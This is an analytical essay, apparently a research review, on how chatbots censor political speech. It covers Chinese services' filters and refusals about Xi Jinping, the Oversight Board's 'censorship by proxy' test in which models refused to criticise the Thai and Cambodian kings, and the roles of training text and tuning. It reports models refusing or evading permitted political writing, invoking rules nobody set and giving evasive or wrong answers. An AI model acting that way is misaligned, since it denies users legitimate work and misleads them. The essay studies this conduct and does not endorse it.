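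Ablove and colleagues point out that collections of training data are too large for anyone to exclude all objectionable content, and that a model can also make things up. A useful model also needs information about Xi, at least to answer questions about trade or diplomacy.

In the next stage, alignment tuning, the standard requires at least one reviewer to approve each safety example. The provider then uses its bank of risky questions to find failures, retrains the model and tests it again. Yu notes that a team of twenty at DeepSeek built safety test cases and varied the wording of questions so that rephrasing one would not make the model fail.

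Several findings suggest that some political avoidance is part of the model itself. DeepSeek's R1 still avoided sensitive subjects when run outside the company's servers, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that smaller models that developers had trained on R1's output also showed this avoidance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) examined R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 for features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. The researchers found one in each model that they associate with alignment to the Chinese government's positions. To measure how much that feature affects the answers, they wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the treatment of government critics.

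Tuning can also become stricter as a company becomes more prominent. The China Media Project reported in June 2025 on tests by SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that put 50 sensitive questions about China to successive DeepSeek models. In Chinese, the V3 model of December 2024 fully answered 52 per cent of the questions. The first R1, released a month later, fully answered 30 per cent, and the R1 update of May 2025 fully answered only one question (2 per cent). Most of the rest received evasive answers, and few were refused outright. Between the two versions of R1, DeepSeek's chief executive had attended a symposium chaired by Xi, and dozens of local governments had adopted the company's models. The timing suggests, but does not prove, pressure from officials or government customers.

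Some of the newer model's replies do mention Xi, but as the leader under whom China is achieving its "great rejuvenation". The updated R1 also became guarded about foreign politicians. Asked in Chinese about Boris Johnson's time in office, it gave a stock reply instead of an answer, while in English it replied in more detail. This makes it seem less likely that the avoidance is meant only to protect Xi's honour. A company that wants to avoid trouble may find it simplest to keep its model from discussing any politicians.

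### Answers that vanish from the screen

Tuning is unreliable because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. One answer called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four cited the official announcement and reports of an extramarital affair. A company that might have to answer to the CAC for all five would want something more dependable, such as a filter.

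The researchers studied filters in the web versions of DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's chatbot. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger blocking, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each version of each question five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. A program typed the questions into the websites as a person would, while the researchers recorded and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's server to compare what the server had sent with what remained on the screen.

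Researchers found blocking at three stages. The service may reject the question before the model starts to answer. Some services search the web first and stop once they have the results. In other cases, the model begins writing, and a filter checks the text as it arrives and cuts it off, sometimes near the end. In DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, the user may see the answer for a moment before an error message replaces it. Baidu's chatbot sent the whole answer but sometimes displayed only a word or two.

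| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

These counts show how much companies under the same rules differ in how often they block answers to these questions. The questions were chosen to cause a block, so the counts do not show how often an ordinary user meets one. The table also leaves out refusals that the model itself wrote, so Doubao may not have answered the remaining questions frankly, despite its low count.

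The services blocked several questions, including "Who is the leader of China?" In one case Qwen's server sent a correct, bland answer that named Xi as president and mentioned his position in the Communist Party, but the user saw a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". DeepSeek also deleted its answers to this question in at least four of the five attempts in each language. The researchers attribute this to Xi's name appearing in the reply. Kimi rejected the question itself in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

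Neither the question nor Qwen's answer was insulting. The most likely explanation is that a filter detected a name but could not distinguish factual information from an insult, so the company's attempt to stop jokes about Xi also hid the fact that he leads the country. A filter that assessed the meaning of the whole answer would make fewer such mistakes, but it would be slower and might miss an insult.

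Filters that check questions were very consistent, and most of the questions they blocked at least once were blocked all five times. Filters that check answers were less consistent. In 349 cases, a service deleted at least one answer to a question, but in only 29 of those did it delete the answer on every attempt. This makes sense because the question stays the same while the model words each answer differently, and only some versions contain a forbidden term.

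The services blocked questions in much the same way when the researchers tried them from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, so none of the five seems to have limited the restrictions to users in China. All of these measurements predate the current standard, and the companies have since replaced the models, so particular questions may well get through now. But the standard requires services to check users' input with keywords or similar tools, and to suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

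### How much more often Chinese models refuse

The study of filters tested only Chinese services and chose questions that were likely to be blocked. Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They normally put the questions to each model in 100 separate conversations, shuffling their order each time.

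With prompts in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models, all versions of GPT and Llama, each refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models it was compared with. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A user could not tell from that answer whether the model was evading the question or did not know who he was.

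All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which fits the idea that censored Chinese text has shaped them. But the difference between languages within one model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so Chinese training text alone cannot explain that gap. Poor engineering is not a good explanation either, because the gap narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions.

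Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not show that regulation caused the refusals. Chinese and American models differ in their data, customers and developers' choices as well as in the laws that apply to them. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This timing is consistent with an effect of regulation, but ChatGLM was developed at a university, which might explain its low refusal rate equally well. The best evidence for a link with regulation probably comes from outside the study, in a standard that sets out which kinds of question companies' models should refuse.

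Pan and Xu counted information about top leaders among the less sensitive subjects because the government publishes so much of it. This seems to contradict the blocking of "Who is the leader of China?", but the two studies accessed the chatbots differently. Pan and Xu sent their questions through the interface that companies offer to software developers, which may not have the same filters as the public website. The website may therefore block an answer naming Xi that the model would otherwise give. In their manual tests, a chatbot also refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

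Most of the models in that study date from 2023, but newer tests still find a gap at some companies. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models will help with influence campaigns, gave 19 models 50 claims that were critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the army suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, willingness to help was less than 10 percentage points lower with these claims than with other political claims. The study attributes the low scores of two Chinese developers partly to political censorship. A high refusal rate in a propaganda test can therefore reflect censorship rather than safety, as when a model refuses to repeat a true statement about Tiananmen.

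### Home politicians in Russian and Western models

Some chatbots made outside China also avoid politicians from their own country. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, by Sander Noels and colleagues at Ghent University, asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 responses were refusals, so most models will describe most politicians when the request is this neutral.

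DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people from China. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, and were especially likely to refuse in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that providers mostly tailor censorship to their domestic audiences.

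"Mostly" is a bit strong. The pattern is clear in these five models, but many of the others showed no particular caution about their own country's politicians. DeepSeek and Qwen also refused most often in Arabic, which is hard to explain as an effort to suit a Chinese audience. Gemini's result shows that a company can become nervous about politicians at home without an insult law, since insulting a president is not a crime in the United States. The likely causes there are elections, complaints of bias and bad publicity.

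The study also tested for soft censorship by checking whether a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models had mentioned. Wenxiaoyan, a Baidu chatbot, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them. This measure is easily skewed, because models that write shorter answers will omit more and most of the models that set the consensus were Western. In the English answers, there was a consensus on accusations of crimes for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures.

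### Criticism compared with collective action

None of this shows whether the models are avoiding criticism of the Chinese government or avoiding helping people organise against it. Political scientists have found that Chinese censors often tolerate harsh criticism on social media, from which the government can learn what people are unhappy about, but remove posts that might bring people together in the street. Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots make the same distinction.

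The study used requests written as if by an ordinary citizen about 18 policy subjects, including pensions, taxes and the length of leaders' terms. Some asked for help organising a lawful and peaceful action, such as a petition or a strike, and others asked for help with individual research and writing. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or invented towns, with almost nothing changed except the place names and the word for the government. This design is much better than comparing different questions, because a model that is only cautious about political requests in general should treat all three versions alike.

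In English, the four Chinese-developed models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set abroad and 28.5 per cent of those set in fictional places. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

Asking for help to organise people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42 per cent of requests to criticise it as an individual. This pattern fits a fear of collective action better than a concern for anyone's dignity.

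But a 42 per cent refusal rate is still high for criticism that mobilises nobody. That figure combines all three settings, so it understates the rate for China. The models refused an average of 86 per cent of requests set in China. Even if they refused every other kind of request set there, they must have refused at least 44 per cent of those for such criticism. The true figure is probably much higher.

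When the researchers asked the models in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four completed the task and correctly labelled solitary political criticism as non-mobilising about 95 per cent of the time. The training or the filters therefore lead the models to refuse criticism that they can identify as solitary. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may block too much because they are unsure what regulators will accept, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effects of other safety training or of the training text.

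In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same as in English, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This is partly because the models evaded more often in Chinese, in 23 per cent of their political answers compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting evasions as refusals made the gap wider, but it was still smaller than in English.

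### What this means for a joke about Xi

The evidence suggests that a Chinese chatbot is unlikely to write a limerick about Xi, even for a user who only wants to read it to a friend. The request concerns China, is unfriendly to the government, and includes Xi's name, which has been enough to make a filter delete a harmless answer. The user would have a fair chance of getting the limerick if chatbots drew the line at organising, as researchers have found on Chinese social media.

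A model also has fewer ways to avoid a request for a joke about Xi. It can answer a question about Taiwan or the South China Sea by repeating the official position, but it has no approved joke to repeat, so it would have to refuse, change the subject or write a flattering poem instead.

A censor could reply that jokes do help people to organise. People who hear strangers laugh at the leader learn that others share their contempt, and they are more willing to protest when they expect others to join them. This is a serious argument about a joke that spreads widely, and it may explain why censors also pursue coded language. Four of the five services in the study by Ablove and colleagues blocked a question in Chinese about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded reference to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen killings. But the argument is much weaker for a private chat, where the user has not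 yet shown the joke to anyone, and the same reasoning would also justify stopping people from complaining about the price of pork.

None of these studies involved asking a Chinese chatbot for a joke about Xi, and no one seems to have published a systematic test of such requests on the public services with their filters running. The closest is an article by Yu, who asked chatbots in early 2024 whether people should be free from government punishment for mocking national leaders. The version of Alibaba's model on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, defended mockery as part of freedom of speech. On a Chinese platform, the company's model replied that the answer depended on the type of government. When Yu pressed it about China, it denied that unfettered mockery was a universal standard.

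DeepSeek's answer was far more deferential. It described national leaders as "symbols of the country and the nation", claimed that any disrespect towards them broke the law, and said that every citizen had a duty to safeguard their dignity. This is close to the reasoning that Turkey's Constitutional Court used to uphold the offence of insulting the president. A chatbot's answer is not a government statement, and companies have replaced these models several times since. Still, the answer suggests that DeepSeek's model had learned an argument for protecting leaders from insult that is absent from the published rules on AI, including the Measures and the standard.

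Researchers could test this avoidance directly and fairly easily by repeatedly asking for the same mild limerick about Xi and about other leaders, in Chinese and in English. Running the requests on both the public website and a downloaded copy of the model would help separate the effects of the website's filters from those of the model's training. Some Chinese products might well treat Xi no differently from other leaders. The China Media Project found in 2025 that the international version of Manus, an AI agent from a company based in China, freely discussed criticism of Xi.

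## Refusals that echo another country's law

Chinese providers have a legal reason to keep jokes about Xi Jinping out of their chatbots. Google, Meta and Anthropic have no comparable duty to refuse requests from users in Australia to criticise or mock the King of Thailand, yet some of their models did so when the Oversight Board tested them in March 2026. The Board calls this censorship by proxy, meaning that a model applies one state's limits on speech to users elsewhere.

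### How the Board tested the models

The Board, which published its results in July 2026, tested ten models from six providers: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), R1 and V3 (DeepSeek), Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (Google), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini (OpenAI), and Grok 4 Fast (xAI). It asked them about ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely use them. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classes the first five as "not free" and the rest as "free".

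Each jurisdiction had four targets: an office such as "the King", a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. The researchers made seven requests about each target. They asked for two pieces of criticism, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. They asked for three yes-or-no opinions, on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. They also asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

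The researchers sent each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. They used Google's and Microsoft's developer interfaces, so the results describe the underlying models and not the chatbots most people use. They used a short system prompt to instruct every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Of the 14,000 planned responses, 13,524 arrived. The other 476 failed for technical reasons, and the Board found no pattern in the failures.

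People labelled 1,090 of the responses as refusals or not, and the researchers used these labels to build seven automatic classifiers, one for each request. An opinion counted as a refusal if it gave both sides roughly equal space and never settled on yes or no. To check the classifiers, pairs of reviewers labelled another 390 responses without seeing the automatic labels. The classifiers agreed with the reviewers 97 per cent of the time. They missed five refusals and wrongly flagged five answers, too few errors to produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

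### Large gaps in some models and none in others

The models refused 34 per cent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions, against 14 per cent for the permissive ones. For opinions, the rate was 41 per cent in both groups, and for violent content it was 92 per cent for the restrictive group and 94 per cent for the permissive one. The models were therefore more reluctant to write criticism of the restrictive jurisdictions, but not more reluctant to discuss them in general.

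The averages hide a great deal. The Board states both rates for these eight models:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

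GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast both treated the two groups of countries alike, but GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests whoever the target was, while Grok refused none. Requests involving violence were an exception for Grok, which refused 89 per cent of those about restrictive jurisdictions and 61 per cent of those about permissive ones. No other model had a meaningful gap in this category.

Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, so the 34 per cent figure probably overstates how often models refuse limericks, which are closer to insults than flyers are. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese models, which were more restrictive about helping people organise than about criticism.

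When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, though mostly not out of approval. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction, 57 per cent mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such responses about permissive ones.

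### Flyers about ten leaders

The Board gives the most detail about flyers criticising named leaders. The table shows how many of five requests three of the models refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni (Cambodia) | Not given | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
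| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté in almost all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, but its refusals about Xi and Mohammed bin Salman cited neutrality or an inability to criticise public figures. Claude Sonnet 4 warned that a flyer about the Thai king could put people at risk. It refused to write one about Erdoğan, citing a rule that it said covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all ten flyers about Trump and Charles. Llama 4 Maverick noted that criticising leaders could be illegal in places including China, but often replied only that it couldn't help. DeepSeek-V3 declined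 to write a flyer about the Saudi government, partly on the grounds that it might amount to interference in a sovereign state.

These stated reasons are weak evidence of why a model refused, but the pattern of refusals is more informative. Turkish courts have convicted thousands of people of insulting the president, while Cambodia only made insulting the king a crime in 2018. Yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan and none about King Sihamoni. If their refusals depended on how many critics a state punishes, Erdoğan should have been among the leaders they refused to criticise most often.

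A more plausible explanation is that English-language writing about Erdoğan contains a lot of ordinary political criticism, so a model has plenty of examples of what the user wants. English-language readers mostly come across King Sihamoni, if at all, as a ceremonial figure or in articles about the law that protects him. The same reasoning might explain why Llama 4 Maverick usually agreed to criticise Mohammed bin Salman, whom the Western press has attacked for years over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. This explanation is a guess, and Claude Sonnet 4's results don't fit it well. Five attempts per leader are also too few to tell whether the difference between three refusals and four is meaningful.

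### What 34 against 14 per cent means

The Board's summary describes the models as more than twice as likely to refuse criticism of repressive governments, based on a ratio of 34% to 14%, or about 2.4. The appendix gives an odds ratio of 8.63, which is easy to misread as "almost nine times as likely".

The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers. A 34 per cent refusal rate means 34 refusals for every 66 answers, or odds of about 0.52. A 14 per cent rate means 14 for every 86, or about 0.16. Dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of about 3.2 for the Board's data.

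The rise from 3.2 to 8.63 comes from the Board's regression, which gives each language model, jurisdiction and target its own baseline odds of refusal and estimates how much a restrictive setting multiplies them. Pooling the responses shrinks the odds ratio when the baselines differ widely, even if the ratio is the same for every language model.

Suppose one model refuses 2 per cent of requests about permissive jurisdictions and another refuses 50 per cent. If each model's odds of refusal are 8.63 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, the models refuse about 15 and 90 per cent of those requests. Their average refusal rate rises from 26 to about 52 per cent, which is an odds ratio of only about 3.1. Both ratios are correct, but 8.63 describes the change within a typical combination of model and target, while 3.1 describes the change across all responses pooled together.

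The regression gives a coefficient of 2.16 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.58. Raising *e* to the power 2.16 gives roughly 8.6. The Board's 95 per cent interval, 2.75 to 27.10, comes from going 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient and converting both limits in the same way. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no association, but it is very wide.

The interval is wide mainly because the Board tested only ten jurisdictions. It collected up to 400 responses to its requests for criticism in each one, but Thailand's law is the same in all 400. Another thousand requests about Thailand would show more about how models treat Thailand, but not whether Thailand is typical. As the appendix describes it, the regression also estimates one multiplier for all ten models, which does not summarise them well because Llama 4 Maverick went from 0 to 30 per cent and GPT-5.2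 barely changed.

The ranking of countries by refusal rate offers a cruder check that doesn't depend on the regression. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, reports that China had the highest refusal rate for criticism, at 45 per cent. A New Humanitarian article reprinted by CounterVortex lists Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the others in the top four. Taiwan came fifth and Turkey sixth. Only two of the 252 ways to choose five jurisdictions out of ten would place the restrictive group this high or higher. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the Board didn't pick its countries at random.

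### Taiwan and other weak points

Taiwan enforces no insult law, so a theory based on law does not easily explain its fifth place. The Board's refusal rates for the ten models average about 24 per cent for Taiwan and 11 per cent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Anthropic's models account for much of the difference. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan and 47.5 per cent of those about the other four, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 and 7.5 per cent respectively.

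Deference to Beijing can't easily explain this, because the Chinese government would welcome a flyer attacking Lai Ching-te. It looks more like general caution about a subject that many people treat as delicate. If so, the same caution may explain some of the refusals about China or Saudi Arabia, and the insult laws there may matter less than the Board's comparison suggests. Leaving Taiwan out would widen the gap, to 34 against 11 per cent, but it wouldn't remove this doubt.

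All five restrictive jurisdictions in the test are authoritarian and enforce insult laws, while all five permissive ones are democracies, so the test can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of a repressive reputation. Adding Spain, a democracy that still has such an offence, would have helped.

The Board also used only one wording for each request. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, as in "There is a protest in Thailand." Nothing in this indicated that the user was in Australia, so a model could reasonably have treated the flyer as one to be handed out in Bangkok. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about China, but it didn't test a request like that. The limerick request mentioned no protest and so is better evidence of censorship by proxy, but the Board's main figure combines the results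 for both requests.

One of the Board's tables contradicts its text. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused a request for criticism, but the table on Taiwan shows it refusing 25 per cent of the requests about Taiwan and 2.6 per cent of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Somebody most likely mixed up the row labels. Weighting the two figures by the number of jurisdictions gives an overall rate of 7 per cent, the text's figure for DeepSeek-V3. The rows labelled Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 match the text's figures for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro respectively, and the two OpenAI rows appear to be swapped. The mistake doesn't affect the 34 and 14 per cent averages, but anyone quoting the table would attribute refusals to the wrong companies.

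### Criticism and a contrary paper

Some outside criticism concerned the Board itself. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* presented the study as part of the Board's effort to extend its influence beyond Meta, and noted that the Board has no formal way to change other companies' policies. The Board also depends on money from Meta, although it receives the money through a trust that Meta doesn't control. These are fair reasons to read its press release carefully, but they don't show a fault in the numbers. Meta's model had one of the larger gaps, so there is little sign that the Board favored its funder.

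*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, November 2025) concludes that refusals do not differ across countries, which seems at first to contradict the Board. The researchers used a model to adapt questions that are politically sensitive in China for the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. They then put these and other sensitive prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama.

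Their own results suggest otherwise. In the same passage, they report that the models complied most often with the American and French prompts and refused the Chinese and Russian ones most, and a note describes the differences between countries as statistically significant. They seem to mean that a model that often refuses prompts about one country will often refuse prompts about the others too. That is a reasonable observation about how readily a model refuses in general, but refusal rates could still depend on the country. China was the only one of the Board's restrictive jurisdictions in this comparison, and the prompts concerned sensitive politics in general, not insults to leaders.

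A bigger problem for the Board's study is that companies have since released newer models. Refusal rates can change a lot between generations. In tests on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found a refusal rate of 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 per cent for GPT-5. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Board's test on later models, although the Board printed its prompts and a repeat would be inexpensive. The Board's percentages for particular models are best read as results for March 2026.

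### Text absorbed in training

The gap may come from the models' training data. The most thorough evidence on how states influence that data is the 2026 *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues, which combined six smaller studies. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

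Much of this text didn't come from official outlets. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrases move through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like part of the general background. A company that only blocked state media websites would miss most of those copies. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist quoted in Tang's *Meta Oversight Board study* (2026), suggests that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources.

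Finding the text in a collection doesn't prove that it changes a model, so the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, extra training on state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to political questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of cases. With 64,000 state-scripted examples, the change was cruder. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the original model called China an autocracy, while the retrained one called it democratic and used the Communist Party's phrase "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, so the language alone wasn't responsible.

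The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in two languages. If Chinese training text contains more state material than English text, a model should describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese. Nine annotators, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75 per cent of comparisons. The figure ranged by model from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for Claude Opus, in versions that were already old when the study appeared.

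The last part of the study covered 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there. The researchers used 6,051 prompts to compare answers in that language with answers in English. The less free a country's press, the more answers in its own language tended to favour its government. Where the press was free, answers in the two languages differed little. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* points out that the paper calls this result "correlational", since countries with unfree media differ in other ways too. The researchers later repeated the comparison on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *Cross-National Audit* shows the same relationship. The repeat left out questions that a model refused in either language, so it can't be used to retest the Board's finding.

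All this is good evidence that censored media can make a model friendlier to a government, but it explains the Board's refusals less well. The Board wrote to the models in English, where state-run Thai or Khmer news should matter least. The Llama experiment produced some spillover into other languages, but it was strongest in those with similar writing systems. A model trained on flattering news should also write a flattering limerick more often than it declines and cites lèse-majesté, though the Board would have counted either response as a refusal.

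That second response more likely comes from the association between the Thai king and arrests. A model would learn this association largely from human rights reports and foreign newspapers, whose writers mostly oppose the law, so the refusals may stem mainly from text published by the free press.

### The same question in two scripts

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, by Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, compares text from a heavily censored environment with text from freer ones by asking the same question in mainland China's simplified characters and in traditional ones. This is possible because a model receives the two scripts as different symbols.

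Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers asked seven American models to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of detained dissidents, and 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. They asked each question ten times in each script. They also trained a classifier to distinguish censored from uncensored writing, using articles from Baidu's online encyclopedia and Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly classified 91 per cent of a separate set of news articles.

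When asked about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "tense relations" with the Han majority if the prompt was in simplified characters, but described camps, surveillance and genocide if it was in traditional characters. In general, answers in traditional characters tended to be more opinionated. Simplified prompts produced significantly more neutral answers in four of the seven models. The classifier also labelled answers to simplified prompts as censored more often in four models, though not the same four.

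Refusals showed the opposite pattern, with the seven models producing 9,835 refusals of Chinese prompts in traditional characters and 7,850 in simplified ones. If censored text made models more likely to refuse, the simplified total should have been higher. Most of the difference came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and sexual subjects produced more refusals than any other category, so the totals are a poor measure of political caution. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, which is too loose a standard. Their study supports the idea that censored text makes answers blander, but gives little support to the idea that it causes refusals.

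### Caution learned in tuning

Alignment tuning is a more likely cause of the refusals, and the strongest clue is in the Board's results. Google presumably trained Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on much the same text, yet Pro refused 30 per cent of the requests to criticise restrictive regimes and Flash refused none. The difference probably comes from something Google did after the first stage of training, although the two models also differ in size. Flash was also among the models most reluctant to give political opinions, which suggests that its tuning distinguished between writing criticism for a user and taking a side.

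Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested the effect of tuning on seven families of small, downloadable models whose developers had released both the base model, straight from the first stage of training, and the tuned chat version. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

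In six of the seven families, tuning shifted the answers towards China if the developer was Chinese and away from it if the developer was Western. That pattern could easily be chance with so few families, and Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent concede that the base models may have had leanings that a multiple-choice question failed to bring out. Their experiment tested which side the models took rather than whether they refused to answer, so it shows that tuning can create political preferences, but not that it created the ones the Board found.

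The Board leans towards a combined explanation, in which training text supplies weak associations and tuning produces the more consistent behaviour. This explanation fits the evidence best. Tuning would make the model generally cautious about illegal or dangerous requests, and the training text would determine which leaders triggered that caution. Grok 4 Fast was presumably trained on text about lèse-majesté too, but its developer had apparently tuned it to comply with most requests, so the association made no difference. A company's staff could produce this pattern without ever discussing Thailand.

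### Whether anyone decided it

The remaining possibility is that companies chose to protect these leaders. This is likely for DeepSeek's treatment of China, since Chinese rules require something close to it and the Board's results show the effect. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers to opinion questions about China were favourable to the country's authorities, as were 84 per cent of R1's. Only 2 per cent of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable to the Turkish authorities. Both models ran on a cloud service outside DeepSeek's control, so the preference must be in the weights.

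There is no comparable evidence for the American companies. They tell users to obey local laws, and a lawyer at one of them might well prefer a refusal to a dispute with the Thai government. But a deliberate rule would probably work more reliably. Gemini 3 Pro wrote one in five of the requested flyers attacking the Thai king, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote all of them. If Google had decided to comply with Article 112, it would be unlikely to leave one of its two current models unrestricted. Suzor thinks that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects. When Osmonbekov asked the companies for comment, Meta declined, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

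The term "censorship by proxy" is slightly misleading, because a proxy normally acts on somebody's behalf. Nobody has shown that Thailand, Cambodia or Saudi Arabia asked these companies for anything, and the Board applies the term whether or not the effect is intentional. The term better describes the effect on users, since a model's learned tendency to refuse can deny a flyer to people whom no Thai court was trying to restrict.

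## Does protecting a leader's dignity prevent harm?

Perhaps nobody at Google or Anthropic decided to shield the King of Thailand from mockery, but an accidental refusal can still be right. Providers tune their models to avoid harm. If mocking a king harms people, refusing to write a limerick that mocks him serves that aim, and the provider has no reason to change the model's behavior.

Defenders of insult laws have an argument for this, though they had people in mind, not chatbots. Put together from their statements, with a last step added for machines, it goes like this:

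1. The leader embodies the community.
2. An insult to the leader therefore wounds the community's members or threatens public order.
3. Wounds of this kind are harms.
4. A system told to avoid harm should therefore not produce the insult.

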